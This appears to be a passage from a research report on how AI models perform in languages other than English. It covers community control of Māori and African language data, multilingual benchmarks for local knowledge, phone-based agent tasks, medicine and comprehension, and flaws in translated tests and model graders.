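Other Māori developers are taking a similar approach. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* reports that Keegan, the academic responsible for a new Māori voice model, has decided not to release it publicly and is discussing guardianship with three iwi. A Wellington company has donated hosting and computing power to run it for a year. This arrangement keeps other companies from taking the model, but running it after the first year will require new funding.

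### Masakhane and the case for open data

Masakhane, a network of African researchers and volunteers, takes a different approach to control. Its members build datasets and models for their own languages and publish them for anyone to use. Nekoto and colleagues described the method in a 2020 paper, which Bird cites as an example of wider participation in the field. They argued that machine translation specialists could not overcome the shortage of data on their own, and they involved everyone the work requires, including translators and evaluators. Some participants had no formal training in the field. The project produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluation for about a third of them.

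Masakhane's members gain control by doing the work themselves, which lets them choose the texts, notice bad translations and publish research under their own names. Once the data is published, they have no more say than anyone else over what a company does with it. Te Hiku keeps control over how companies use its data, but far fewer developers can work on it.

Suppose a community has recorded 300 hours of speech. If it publishes the recordings, every laboratory can use them to improve its products, and speakers may soon get better service in apps they already have, but the laboratories keep the revenue and owe the community nothing. If it restricts the recordings, it can demand payment, a share in the product or a say in how the product works. But if no company accepts the terms, speakers get only what the community can build itself. Te Hiku concedes in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that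 people who withhold Indigenous knowledge to prevent exploitation may also keep it from their own communities.

Te Hiku was in a strong position to refuse. Māori make up about 17 percent of New Zealand's population, and Kukutai describes the tribes as a considerable political and economic force. Te Hiku also had decades of recordings and government research grants. Few communities have comparable advantages, and for many of those without them, refusing would mean having no speech recognition at all. Masakhane's approach suits these communities better. Like Masakhane, large data collection projects and the Gates Foundation's joint commitment favour open data.

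Communities still have a good reason to restrict data at first, because they can open a restricted collection later but cannot recall recordings that companies have already copied and used for training. But waiting harms a language whose fluent speakers are old. Offering a tool without its data, as Te Hiku does, avoids some of this conflict because other developers can build on the tool straight away. Those developers then depend on one small organisation, which says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that it cannot respond to every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities.

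### Who can refuse on behalf of a language

Bird admits that "no community speaks with a single voice" and that outsiders can side with particular clans or gatekeepers without realising it. Māori disagreed openly about Lionbridge. The commentator Karaitiana Taiuru, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, praised Te Hiku's work but argued that it had a conflict of interest because it was competing with a larger company for the right to digitise the language. Taiuru wrote that no person or iwi owns Māori, that many advocates had fought for people to share it, and that the government had budgeted almost $99 million in 2018 to promote Māori language and culture. But Taiuru also warned in the post that speakers permanently lose control of their recorded voices, and described automated Māori translation as colonisation, whoever builds it.

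Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o te Reo Māori* (2025) reports that by September 2025 Taiuru thought companies had already obtained the Māori language, and was warning that genealogies and oral traditions needed careful handling. The New Zealand Government's guidance for public agencies, *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI*, notes that Māori representatives hold diverse views on the state's use of generative AI.

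Supporters of broad inclusion reply that some speakers' refusal should not deprive others of a service they want. A Māori parent who would like a chatbot to help her child with homework has not asked Te Hiku to refuse on her behalf. If she is willing to give a company her own recordings, it is hard to see what right anyone has to stop her, and people who dislike the result can decline to use it.

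This reply is strong for everyday speech but weaker for genealogies, where one member's consent is not enough because the records include information about relatives who never agreed to share it. Guardians have a good claim over a particular archive because they can say who made the recordings and on what terms. But nobody has a comparable claim over the grammar and vocabulary of a language that many thousands of people speak and state schools teach.

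Those who refuse may also be unable to avoid the effects of a bad model. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, quotes Jones as saying, about pronunciation, that doing harm to a language can be "worse than doing nothing at all". Fluent speakers notice a chatbot's mistakes and ignore them, but if many people are relearning a language, a popular chatbot could teach the same mistakes to thousands of them, and elders who never use it would hear those mistakes from their grandchildren. Fluent speakers of such a language have a good case for testing a product before its release, and for delaying one that fails.

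Requiring companies to pay fluent speakers for testing, and to act on what they find, would give communities a narrower power than a veto over every model. Most communities could exercise it without owning any data. For a language like Amharic, with tens of millions of speakers, no organisation could plausibly refuse on behalf of all of them. For a language with a few hundred speakers in one valley, a community meeting might come close. If the people at that meeting refused and a company went ahead anyway, it could hardly claim to be serving them.

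## How large the gap remains beyond translated exams

By November 2026, the best models had almost closed the gap on translated exams. But people also ask models about their own country's rules and customs, give them errands such as moving a meeting, and describe symptoms to them. The gap is larger on some of these tasks, and a few of the worst results are in languages with a lot of text, such as Japanese.

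### Questions from local exams

INCLUDE-2.0, the November 2026 collection of local exam questions in 91 languages, tests what a model knows about the places where people speak a language. Romanou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of question:

- **region-agnostic**: the answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics or anatomy
- **region-conditional**: the answer depends on the country, like a voting age or a speed limit
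- **region-anchored**: the question asks for a fixed fact about one place that English reference works cover, like a capital city or a major war
- **region-embedded**: the question asks for a fixed fact found mainly in local or specialist sources, like the name of a traditional instrument

GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into categories. On a sample of 100, its labels matched those of two human annotators about 80 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 76 percent of the time, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat unclear.

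GPT-5.5 also produced the English translations. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers, averaged over languages, first in the original language and then in English. Random guessing would get about 25 percent right. The first four models are commercial and the last three are open-weight.

| Questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
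|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 81.1 / 75.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 72.1 / 73.2 | 70.9 / 72.1 | 64.3 / 71.6 | 37.5 / 53.8 |
| Conditional | 77.7 / 69.7 | 76.2 / 71.6 | 75.9 / 67.7 | 64.8 / 64.4 | 66.5 / 65.2 | 54.6 / 58.2 | 36.9 / 43.6 |
| Anchored | 86.4 / 81.7 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 79.4 / 80.4 | 80.0 / 77.9 | 62.7 / 72.6 | 38.4 / 57.6 |
| Embedded | 75.2 / 63.3 | 72.5 / 63.4 | 67.0 / 60.8 | 62.5 / 55.7 | 57.0 / 51.0 | 43.1 / 45.1 | 29.5 / 35.4 |
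| All | 79.7 / 71.2 | 77.5 / 71.3 | 74.5 / 70.2 | 70.1 / 66.8 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 58.6 / 62.0 | 34.7 / 47.0 |

All four commercial models did better in the original language than in English. This suggests that understanding the question is no longer these models' main difficulty in most languages. It does not mean that they serve speakers of these languages better than English speakers, because English speakers would ask about different things.

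Flaws in the translations probably explain part of the advantage. Nobody checked all of them, and the largest subject in the collection is language and linguistics. A question about Turkish grammar, for example, may make little sense in English. Even on region-agnostic questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original language, which local knowledge cannot explain. But the advantage was much larger for region-embedded facts (11.9 points for Gemini and 9.1 for GPT-5.5). Models may recall such facts more easily in the language people wrote them down in, although names for local customs are also among the hardest things to translate.

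Either way, the results are a strong argument against translating users' questions into English for the best models, at least when the questions are about local matters. Weaker models still benefit from translation, because reading the original language is still a large part of their difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B gained 12 points overall from the English versions, and most other open-weight models also improved.

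The commercial models averaged 14.5 points lower on region-embedded facts than on region-anchored ones, and the open-weight models 14.4 points lower. The drop was larger when the commercial models answered in English, so they must lack many of these facts. Some drop is expected, since region-embedded facts are by definition ones that English sources rarely cover. INCLUDE-2.0 also has no exams written in English, so it cannot show whether an English speaker asking about an equally obscure local custom would get better answers.

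Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model, trailed Gemini 3.5 Flash by 12.4 points overall and by 18.2 points on region-embedded facts. A ministry that wants to run its own model would lose the most accuracy on the questions most specific to its country. A larger open-weight model may not narrow the language gap. Romanou and colleagues found that larger models answered more region-agnostic questions correctly, but found no reliable evidence that the difference between English and the original language shrank. Their estimate is too uncertain to rule out a useful improvement.

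OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released more capable models than those tested. The two OpenAI models also ran at a low reasoning setting, so their scores may understate what they could do.

### Where the missing facts are

Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models did no better than chance on it in either language. Overall, 13.6 percent of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions were knowledge-dark. The share was much higher for Ghana (34.2 percent), Nigeria (30.0 percent) and Ethiopia (25.3 percent), while Kenya was close to the average at 15.2 percent.

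These shares are weaker evidence about the best models than the label "dark" suggests, because only four of the 23 models are commercial. If those four answered a question correctly and the other 19 failed, the group's accuracy would be 17 percent, which is below chance, so the question would still count as dark.

Results for individual African languages are often poor even for the best model. In Ewe, Ga and Dangme, three languages of Ghana, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 45 to 46 percent. In Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, it scored 23.3 percent and the far smaller Gemma 3 4B led with 27.0 percent, both about what guessing would score.

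The Oromo questions need checking before that score is treated as a measure of the models' ability. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored only 31.7 percent in Galician, which is so close to Portuguese that a model fluent in one should read the other easily. A fault in the Galician questions or answer key seems more likely than near-total ignorance, and the Oromo result could have a similar cause. Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages.

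A single score for a language can also hide differences between regions. Averaged over the models, asking in Chinese instead of English raised accuracy by 3.6 points on regional questions from mainland China but lowered it by 1.2 points on those from Hong Kong.

### Carrying out tasks on a phone

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The phone's fictional owner might ask the agent to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email a broker.

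The tasks test four abilities, with 160 tasks for each: searching for information, executing a series of actions, adapting when circumstances change, and noticing that a request is ambiguous. The researchers used Gemma 4 31B to translate the requests and the phone's contents into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Mandarin and Japanese. All ten languages have plenty of digital text, so the results are weak evidence of how models perform in a language like Yoruba.

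A grading program compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email or deleting a contact, with the actions a correct solution requires. Another model judges free text, including the agent's final answer. Each agent gets three attempts at a task, and the main score, pass@3, is the percentage of tasks it solves at least once.

| Agent | English | Average of ten languages | Gap in points |
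|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (open-weight) | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
| Kimi 2.6 (open-weight) | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (open-weight) | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

On translated exams, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came within two points of their English scores in high- and mid-resource languages. Both models lost 9 to 10 points as agents. An agent has to understand the request, find the right items, act on them and write a suitable reply, and one misunderstanding is enough to fail the task.

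The main score also overstates how useful the agents are, because people normally ask once and expect the job to be done. Opus 4.7 can usually find a solution in German or Hindi, but not reliably. On a single attempt, it solved about 71 percent of tasks in English and 57 percent in the other languages. It succeeded on all three attempts at 57 percent of tasks in English but only 40 percent in the other languages.

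Most of the additional failures came from agents taking the wrong number of actions or writing replies that the judging model rejected. These accounted for 10.6 and 6.2 points, respectively, of Opus 4.7's increase in failures. Errors in quantities, such as the number of emails retrieved, hardly increased. Outside English, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 also spent more of their steps looking things up and fewer making changes.

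The gap varied considerably by language. With three attempts, Opus 4.7 scored about 3 points lower in Spanish than in English, and 13 points lower in Japanese. The researchers traced failures in 88 of 939 scenarios in Mandarin, Hindi and Japanese to script, most often because the agent searched for only one written form of an item.

In one example, a difference in grammar changed what an agent did. The user asks it to "Delete my contact from the US", but the phone has two American contacts. In English, the singular "contact" conflicts with there being two, and Opus 4.7 asked which one to delete. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian don't require nouns to be marked as singular or plural, and in those languages it deleted both. The researchers classify this as a translation fault because the translated request lost the clue that the user meant one contact. But a Japanese speaker could naturally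 phrase the request the same way, and a careful assistant would ask before deleting both contacts.

### Whether larger models or more reasoning help

Caciolai and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5, an open-weight family, with one attempt per task. From the smallest model to the largest, the English score rose from 17.8 to 31.6 percent and the average for the other languages from 9.7 to 18.8 percent. The gap widened from 8 to 13 points, although the other languages' average rose from 55 to 60 percent of the English score. Neither result is evidence that size alone will soon close the gap.

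More reasoning narrowed the gap only a little. The researchers ran Opus 4.7 at two high effort settings in Italian, Japanese and Turkish, and the average gap fell from 9.2 points at the lower setting to 7.8 at the higher one. At the higher setting, the gap disappeared for adapting to changes but was still 12.4 points for executing a series of actions. The test covered only one model and three languages, so another company's model might gain more from extra reasoning.

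### How much of the agents' gap is real

An agent can also fail because the translation is wrong or the grader makes a mistake. To estimate how often this happened, Caciolai and colleagues had AI agents compare records of Opus 4.7's failures with its successful English attempts. They attributed 55 percent of the gap to the agent itself, 35 percent to translation faults and 10 percent to the grader. Five human reviewers agreed with 128 of 140 sampled classifications.

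If these shares apply to Opus 4.7's 14-point gap on a single attempt, the model's own errors account for about 8 points. That may be somewhat too high, because an agent can fail even when the user ends up with the right event. For example, an agent might create an event without inviting someone, then delete it and create it again correctly. The grader counts actions, so it fails this agent, and the classification treats the failure as the agent's error.

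Translation faults were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The researchers estimate that they made 6.4 percent of task-language combinations impossible to solve. In one task, the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese translations turned "events whose titles begin with 'Research'" into a request about job titles, so the agent found nothing. Correcting these tasks would close less than half of the measured gap.

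These estimates apply only to Opus 4.7, and the split could be quite different for a weaker agent. All three companies have since replaced the commercial models that were compared. The newer models have probably improved in every language, but better exam scores are not good evidence that the gap between languages has closed when the models work as agents.

### Medical questions

A wrong answer about a medicine can do more harm than a calendar mistake. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) is the largest multilingual comparison in medicine. It tested 56 models in 12 languages on 9,670 questions from six existing datasets, and ran every question five times. Four of the datasets are multiple-choice exams, and two ask whether a statement follows from a medical text. This is still a translated test, because Claude models translated the questions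 and medical experts who knew the languages checked only samples.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average across all languages and datasets (77.3 percent), followed by o4-mini (77.2), GPT-5 (76.0) and Claude Sonnet 4 (75.2). The best open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b (74.7) and DeepSeek-R1 (74.6), were less than three points behind Gemini. That gap is much smaller than the one on local exams, perhaps because medical knowledge is mostly the same everywhere and well documented in English.

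Nearly all the models did significantly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first of the five runs on BioNLI, a dataset that tests whether models can tell if a conclusion follows from biomedical research.

| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
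| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.2 | 67.6 | 54.7 | 53.4 | 47.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.4 | 62.8 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 47.8 |
| o4-mini | 73.4 | 71.2 | 61.5 | 54.5 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7 | 60.7 | 53.6 | 54.6 | 63.5 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.3 | 62.1 | 50.9 | 49.5 | 54.5 | 50.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.6 | 63.0 | 67.7 | 57.8 | 49.8 | 42.4 |

The gaps are large, but results on this dataset are erratic. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 50.2 percent in English and 70.9 percent in Yoruba, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.5 percent in English and 69.1 percent in Wolof. Neither model is likely to read these languages better than English. A model that understands little of a text may give the same answer every time and score well if that answer is often correct. Individual figures are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

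Training a model on medical material did not always improve its results. MedGemma 27B averaged 64.8 percent, compared with 58.8 for the general model it came from, but several other medical models did worse than their general counterparts. Reasoning usually helped more. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, averaged 5.4 points more than DeepSeek-V3, which does not.

Yang and colleagues also tested 30 open-ended health questions in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and again found differences between languages. Thirty questions are too few to measure the gap precisely. They also did not test long conversations between patients and clinicians, where a model might ask for a missing detail or compound an early misunderstanding.

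Newer models have since replaced all four leading commercial models tested, and GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting. Claude's Sonnet line has improved greatly on translated general exams, so its medical gap has probably shrunk too. A clinic would still be unwise to rely on that improvement without testing the model on medical questions in the languages its patients speak.

### Understanding a short passage

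English is not always the language a model understands best. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, tested comprehension with very short scenarios that require almost no outside knowledge. For example, after reading "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", the reader must answer whether Mary deceived Lucy. They adapted an English test into 11 other languages, gave it to 40 native speakers of each language, and ran each model 40 times per language. The table gives estimated percentages of correct answers, ordered by the models' average.

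| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| German | 94 | 87 | 82 | 88 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| Dutch | 95 | 77 | 89 | 85 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Arabic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
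| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People did about equally well in every language, while the models varied widely. None of the three models did best in English. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher in Catalan than in English, though Catalan has far fewer speakers and much less text. The models matched people in only two cases, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. They were generally more accurate in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish.

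The Japanese result is the most surprising. The models did barely better than random guessing, which would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right. Yet Japanese is one of the best-resourced languages, and current models score nearly as well in it as in English on translated exams. Either a model can do well on exams in a language and still get wrong who did what to whom, or something about the Japanese sentences made them unusually hard for these models.

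The makers of all three models have since released more capable ones, and models that reason before answering may handle such sentences much better. The study is still good evidence that English isn't always a model's best language, and that models can fail in surprising ways even in languages with plenty of text.

### The gap by task, model and resource class

The table below gives the difference from English in percentage points, using the resource classes of Joshi and colleagues. A minus sign means the model did worse than in English. Comparing models or languages within a task is reasonable, but the tasks differ too much in difficulty and scoring to rank them by gap size.

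Among well-resourced languages, resource class hardly predicted how much the agents' performance dropped. Opus 4.7's performance dropped slightly less in Indonesian, a class 3 language, than in the average class 5 language. The medical results suggest a much larger drop in class 2. The agent, medical and comprehension tests include no language from classes 0 and 1, which contain nearly all languages.

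| Task | Models | Languages | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated general exam | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | High-resource group | −1.2 to −1.8 |
| Translated general exam | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low-resource group | −4.0 to −5.0 |
| Local exams, original question against its English translation | Four commercial models | 91 languages, mixed classes | +3.3 to +8.5 |
| Local exams, original question against its English translation | Open-weight models | 91 languages, mixed classes | −12.3 to +2.6 |
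| Phone tasks, three attempts | Claude Opus 4.7 | Five languages in class 5 | −9.5 |
| Phone tasks, three attempts | Claude Opus 4.7 | Four languages in class 4 | −9.2 |
| Phone tasks, three attempts | Claude Opus 4.7 | Indonesian (class 3) | −6.7 |
| Phone tasks, three attempts | Four open-weight models | Ten languages, classes 3 to 5 | −11.9 to −18.4 |
| Biomedical inference | Four leading commercial models of 2025 | Spanish (class 5) | −2.2 to −10.6 |
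| Biomedical inference | Four leading commercial models of 2025 | Average of Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof (class 2) | −12.9 to −25.7 |
| Biomedical inference | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | Average of Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof (class 2) | −16.2 to −23.1 |
| Short-passage comprehension | GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 | Spanish (class 5) | +1 to +16 |
| Short-passage comprehension | GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 | Japanese (class 5) | −23 to −32 |
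| Short-passage comprehension | GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 | Greek (class 3) | −10 to −25 |

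## Whether tests measure the same thing in every language

Mistakes in translated questions can make a language gap look too large, because a model that reads Thai well still loses marks if the Thai version of a question is wrong. The gap can also look too small when the questions don't require local knowledge. A model can answer a Thai question about American voters from what it learned in English, without knowing anything about Thailand.

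Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* how much of a performance gap between languages can come from the test itself. They studied MGSM, a standard multilingual set of maths problems, and at first found a consistent gap in both high- and low-resource languages. But some of the translations contained errors, and there was no standard way to extract the final answer from a model's reply. After they fixed both problems, most of the gap disappeared.

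### Questions that require Western knowledge

For *Global MMLU*, 200 annotators read 2,850 of the original English exam questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects. They marked 28 percent as culturally sensitive, meaning that answering them required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. The share was 68 percent in the humanities but only 3 percent in science and mathematics. Most of the cultural knowledge was Western, and about 85 percent of the regional knowledge concerned North America or Europe. One question is about voting behaviour in the United States, and another is about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business.

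The researchers then ranked 14 models in each language on all the annotated questions, on only the culture-neutral ones and on only the culturally sensitive ones. Compared with the ranking on all questions, the reported change in places averaged 3.7 on the neutral questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. Judging from the published table of changes, these figures appear to add up the movements of all 14 models in a language, so the average model moved only about a quarter of a place on the neutral questions and half a place on the sensitive ones.

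Part of the difference arises because neutral questions make up 72 percent of the full set, so a ranking based on them cannot differ much from the overall one. The sensitive questions also include very little science, which helps models that are good at history and law. In English, however, models moved a total of 4 places on both sets, so the mix of subjects may not fully explain the difference.

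The content of the questions matters more than these small changes in rank. Over a quarter of the exam tests knowledge that is mostly about the West, and a good score on those questions in Yoruba mainly shows that a model can recall American facts in Yoruba. Models did much worse on the INCLUDE-2.0 questions about facts found mainly in local sources. Leaving out the American questions would not make Global-MMLU a test of such local knowledge, because it contains no new questions about other cultures.

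### When machine translation is good enough

Global-MMLU combines professional translations for 14 languages, volunteers' corrections for 11 and uncorrected output from Google Translate for 16. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *MMLU-ProX* that this mixture makes it hard to tell whether a low score reflects the model or the translation. They used one procedure to translate a harder exam, with ten options per question, into 28 languages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated each question, then critiqued and revised its translation, and a model from OpenAI checked for remaining errors.

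In 15 of the languages, two professional translators rated a sample of 280 of the 11,829 questions from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Only the Yoruba law questions were rated low enough to need retranslating. But the average accuracy rating was 4.90 in Korean and 4.06 in Yoruba, so translation errors may explain some of the models' lower scores in Yoruba. The other 13 languages had no such check.

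Some of the published scores also suggest problems with how the scoring program read the answers. GPT-4o scored 59.9 percent in English, 70.6 percent in Serbian and 45.8 percent in Japanese. InternLM3 8B scored 0.0 percent in Czech, although random guessing would score about 10 percent. Most likely, the model did not give its answers in a format the program could read.

Machine translation of a test works only if translation programs can handle the language. In *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on 112 exam questions in Latvian and Giriama. Latvian has about 1.75 million speakers, and Giriama, a mainly oral Kenyan language, has about 700,000. For Latvian, they compared the output of a free translation service with a version corrected by a fluent speaker. The models averaged 83.6 percent in English, 74.3 percent in corrected Latvian and 71.3 percent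 in uncorrected Latvian. The three-point difference between the Latvian versions is not statistically significant. If the difference is real, translation errors account for about a quarter of the 12.3-point gap between English and uncorrected Latvian.

For Giriama, the researchers skipped machine translation because the programs often misidentified the language as Swahili. A native speaker translated the questions instead, and the models averaged 47.6 percent. Because only one person translated the questions, translation mistakes could explain part of that low score.

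One of the questions asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492 according to a children's rhyme. The answer is "blue", which rhymes with "ninety-two" in English. Even a perfect translation into Giriama or Latvian would only test whether a model remembers an English nursery rhyme.

### How one lost word changes the answer

In one of the phone tasks that Caciolai and colleagues translated, the user asks for "cities I booked a cab to this month". Suppose the user's only trip was from Lyon to Geneva. In English, "to" limits the answer to destinations, so the correct answer is Geneva. The Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian translations dropped "to", and the request became something like "cities where I booked a cab". An agent that follows this request correctly also lists Lyon, but it fails the task because the grader still accepts only Geneva.

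*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a similar error in a maths problem about vacant apartments. In the Chinese version, every apartment is vacant, which changes the correct answer from 40 to 500. A model that reads the Chinese correctly will answer 500 and be marked wrong. It could get 40 only by luck or by having memorised the English original.

Other errors leave a question without a clear answer. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Slovenian exam question in which the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became identical. In a Danish law question, 200 acres later became 200 hectares, an area about two and a half times as large.

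A translation can also give the answer away. Suppose an English question asks whether the lamp or the desk was "too wide". Spanish uses "ancha" for a lamp and "ancho" for a desk, so the adjective reveals the answer and makes a model's Spanish look better than it is. According to *Recovered in Translation* (2026), such leaks can occur when people or programs translate questions and answers separately.

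A program can easily compare the numbers in two versions of a question, but *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* warns that this catches only some errors. The comparison would miss the cab request and the Slovenian options, for example, so someone who knows both languages has to read the questions.

### When one model grades another

A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but written answers need a reader. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use another language model instead. The model receives the question, often with a marking guide or a reference answer, and either scores one answer or picks the better of two. The 2023 study that introduced the method found that, in English, leading models agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time.

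Agreement falls in low-resource languages because the grader, like the models it grades, is often weak in them. A grader with poor comprehension of Odia cannot reliably tell a good Odia answer from a bad one, and may instead give higher scores to longer answers or to answers from its own model family. Few models can write some of these languages at all, so there may be no unrelated model to use as a grader.

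Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reviewed 33 papers that used language models as graders. Twenty-three compared the grader with people or reference answers in at least one language, sometimes only in English. One team built a grader for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no check, and three of those used graders on text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

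One study found that language models used as graders agreed with people less in Bengali and Odia. Another found that model graders were inconsistent across 25 languages, especially low-resource ones. When people disagreed about an answer, GPT-4 tended to give it a higher score, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. This leniency makes the language gap look smaller than it is.

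Doğruöz and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- check the grader against people in every language they use it for
- have people judge at least a small sample of the answers, and report which dialects and subjects those people know
- use simpler measures where they work as well, such as comparing an answer's wording with a reference, which can reveal that a model has answered in the wrong variety of a language
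- test cultural knowledge separately from language ability, and consider specialised fields such as medicine and law

Caciolai and colleagues checked their grader more carefully than most researchers do. They began with English records of agents' work that people had already marked as passes or failures, and tested two grading models on them, each with two sets of instructions. The original instructions contained only English examples, which could lead a grader to reject a correct reply in Hindi, so they wrote a second set for use in any language. All four combinations matched the human judgments about equally well in English.

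Simple checks, such as counting an agent's actions, decided many of these cases. The more important test was therefore on the 153 records where the grading model's own judgement mattered. The chosen grader agreed with people on 151 of them. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The grader and the people each passed about two thirds of the records, so they would have agreed on about 55 percent by chance. They actually agreed on 98.7 percent, which gives a kappa of (0.987 − 0.551) ÷ 0.449, or about 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement.

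The researchers then translated the records into the ten other languages and ran the grader again. They compared its verdicts with the human verdicts on the English records, assuming that a faithful translation deserves the same verdict. Kappa ranged from 0.89 in Turkish, or about 8 disagreements in 153, to 0.97 in Mandarin. This is good evidence that translation hardly changes the grader's verdicts, but it does not establish that Turkish speakers would agree with them, especially about Turkish that an agent wrote itself. In one Spanish task, the grader rejected a message for misspelling a name that the agent had spelled correctly.

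### Asking about grammar in different ways

The way researchers put a question to a model also affects the result. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair is correct, and the other contains a single wrong form, such as "the points system act as a guide". They tested open-weight models from six families in four ways:

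- **direct**: see which of the two sentences the model considers more probable
- **English cue**: do the same after an English sentence such as "The following is a sentence in German"
- **native cue**: do the same after a similar sentence in the language itself
- **question**: ask the model in English which sentence is correct

The table shows the percentage of correct choices for instruction-tuned models, averaged over the 101 languages. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

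| Method | Largest model in each of six families | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| English cue | 80.1 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Native cue | 80.6 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| Question | 69.6 | 82.3 | 57.3 |

Llama scored 3 points higher than Gemma on the direct comparison but 25 points lower when asked a question. Someone who used only one method could draw the wrong conclusion about which model is better at grammar.

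The native cue's advantage over the direct method was largest in low-resource languages, so testing bare sentences underestimates models' competence in those languages. Chen and Jumelet therefore recommend the native cue. However, it beat the English cue by only half a point on average, and Gemma 4 did better with the English cue. Most of the benefit seems to come from indicating which language will follow.

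A large gap remained in any case. On the direct comparison, the models averaged 94.5 percent in the seven languages with the most web text and 62.5 percent in the 36 with the least. Those 36 include ancient languages such as Gothic, so the lower figure is a poor measure of how well models serve living speakers. The test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in models that offer it.

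### Languages that no test reaches

Tests that cover more languages usually measure fewer skills. *MuBench* (2025) translates a range of English tests into the 61 languages with the most native speakers. MultiWikiQA, cited in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), tests reading comprehension in more than 300 languages. Chang and Bafna (2025) built the widest test, *ChiKhaPo*, from dictionaries and other texts. It covers more than 2,700 languages, but only for two tasks based on translating words. The six leading models they tested did poorly on it.

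| Test | Main content | Languages | Share of Ethnologue's 7,164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | Translated exam, ten options | 29 | 0.4% |
| Global-MMLU | Translated exam, four options | 42 | 0.6% |
| MuBench | Several translated tests | 61 | 0.9% |
| INCLUDE-2.0 | Local exams | 91 | 1.3% |
| MultiBLiMP | Grammatical agreement | 101, some extinct | under 1.4% |
| MultiWikiQA | Reading comprehension | over 300 | about 4% |
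| ChiKhaPo | Translating words | over 2,700 | about 38% |

MuBench covers a much larger share of people than of languages. Its 61 languages are the first languages of over 60 percent of the world's population, but more than 2 billion people have a first language that it doesn't include.

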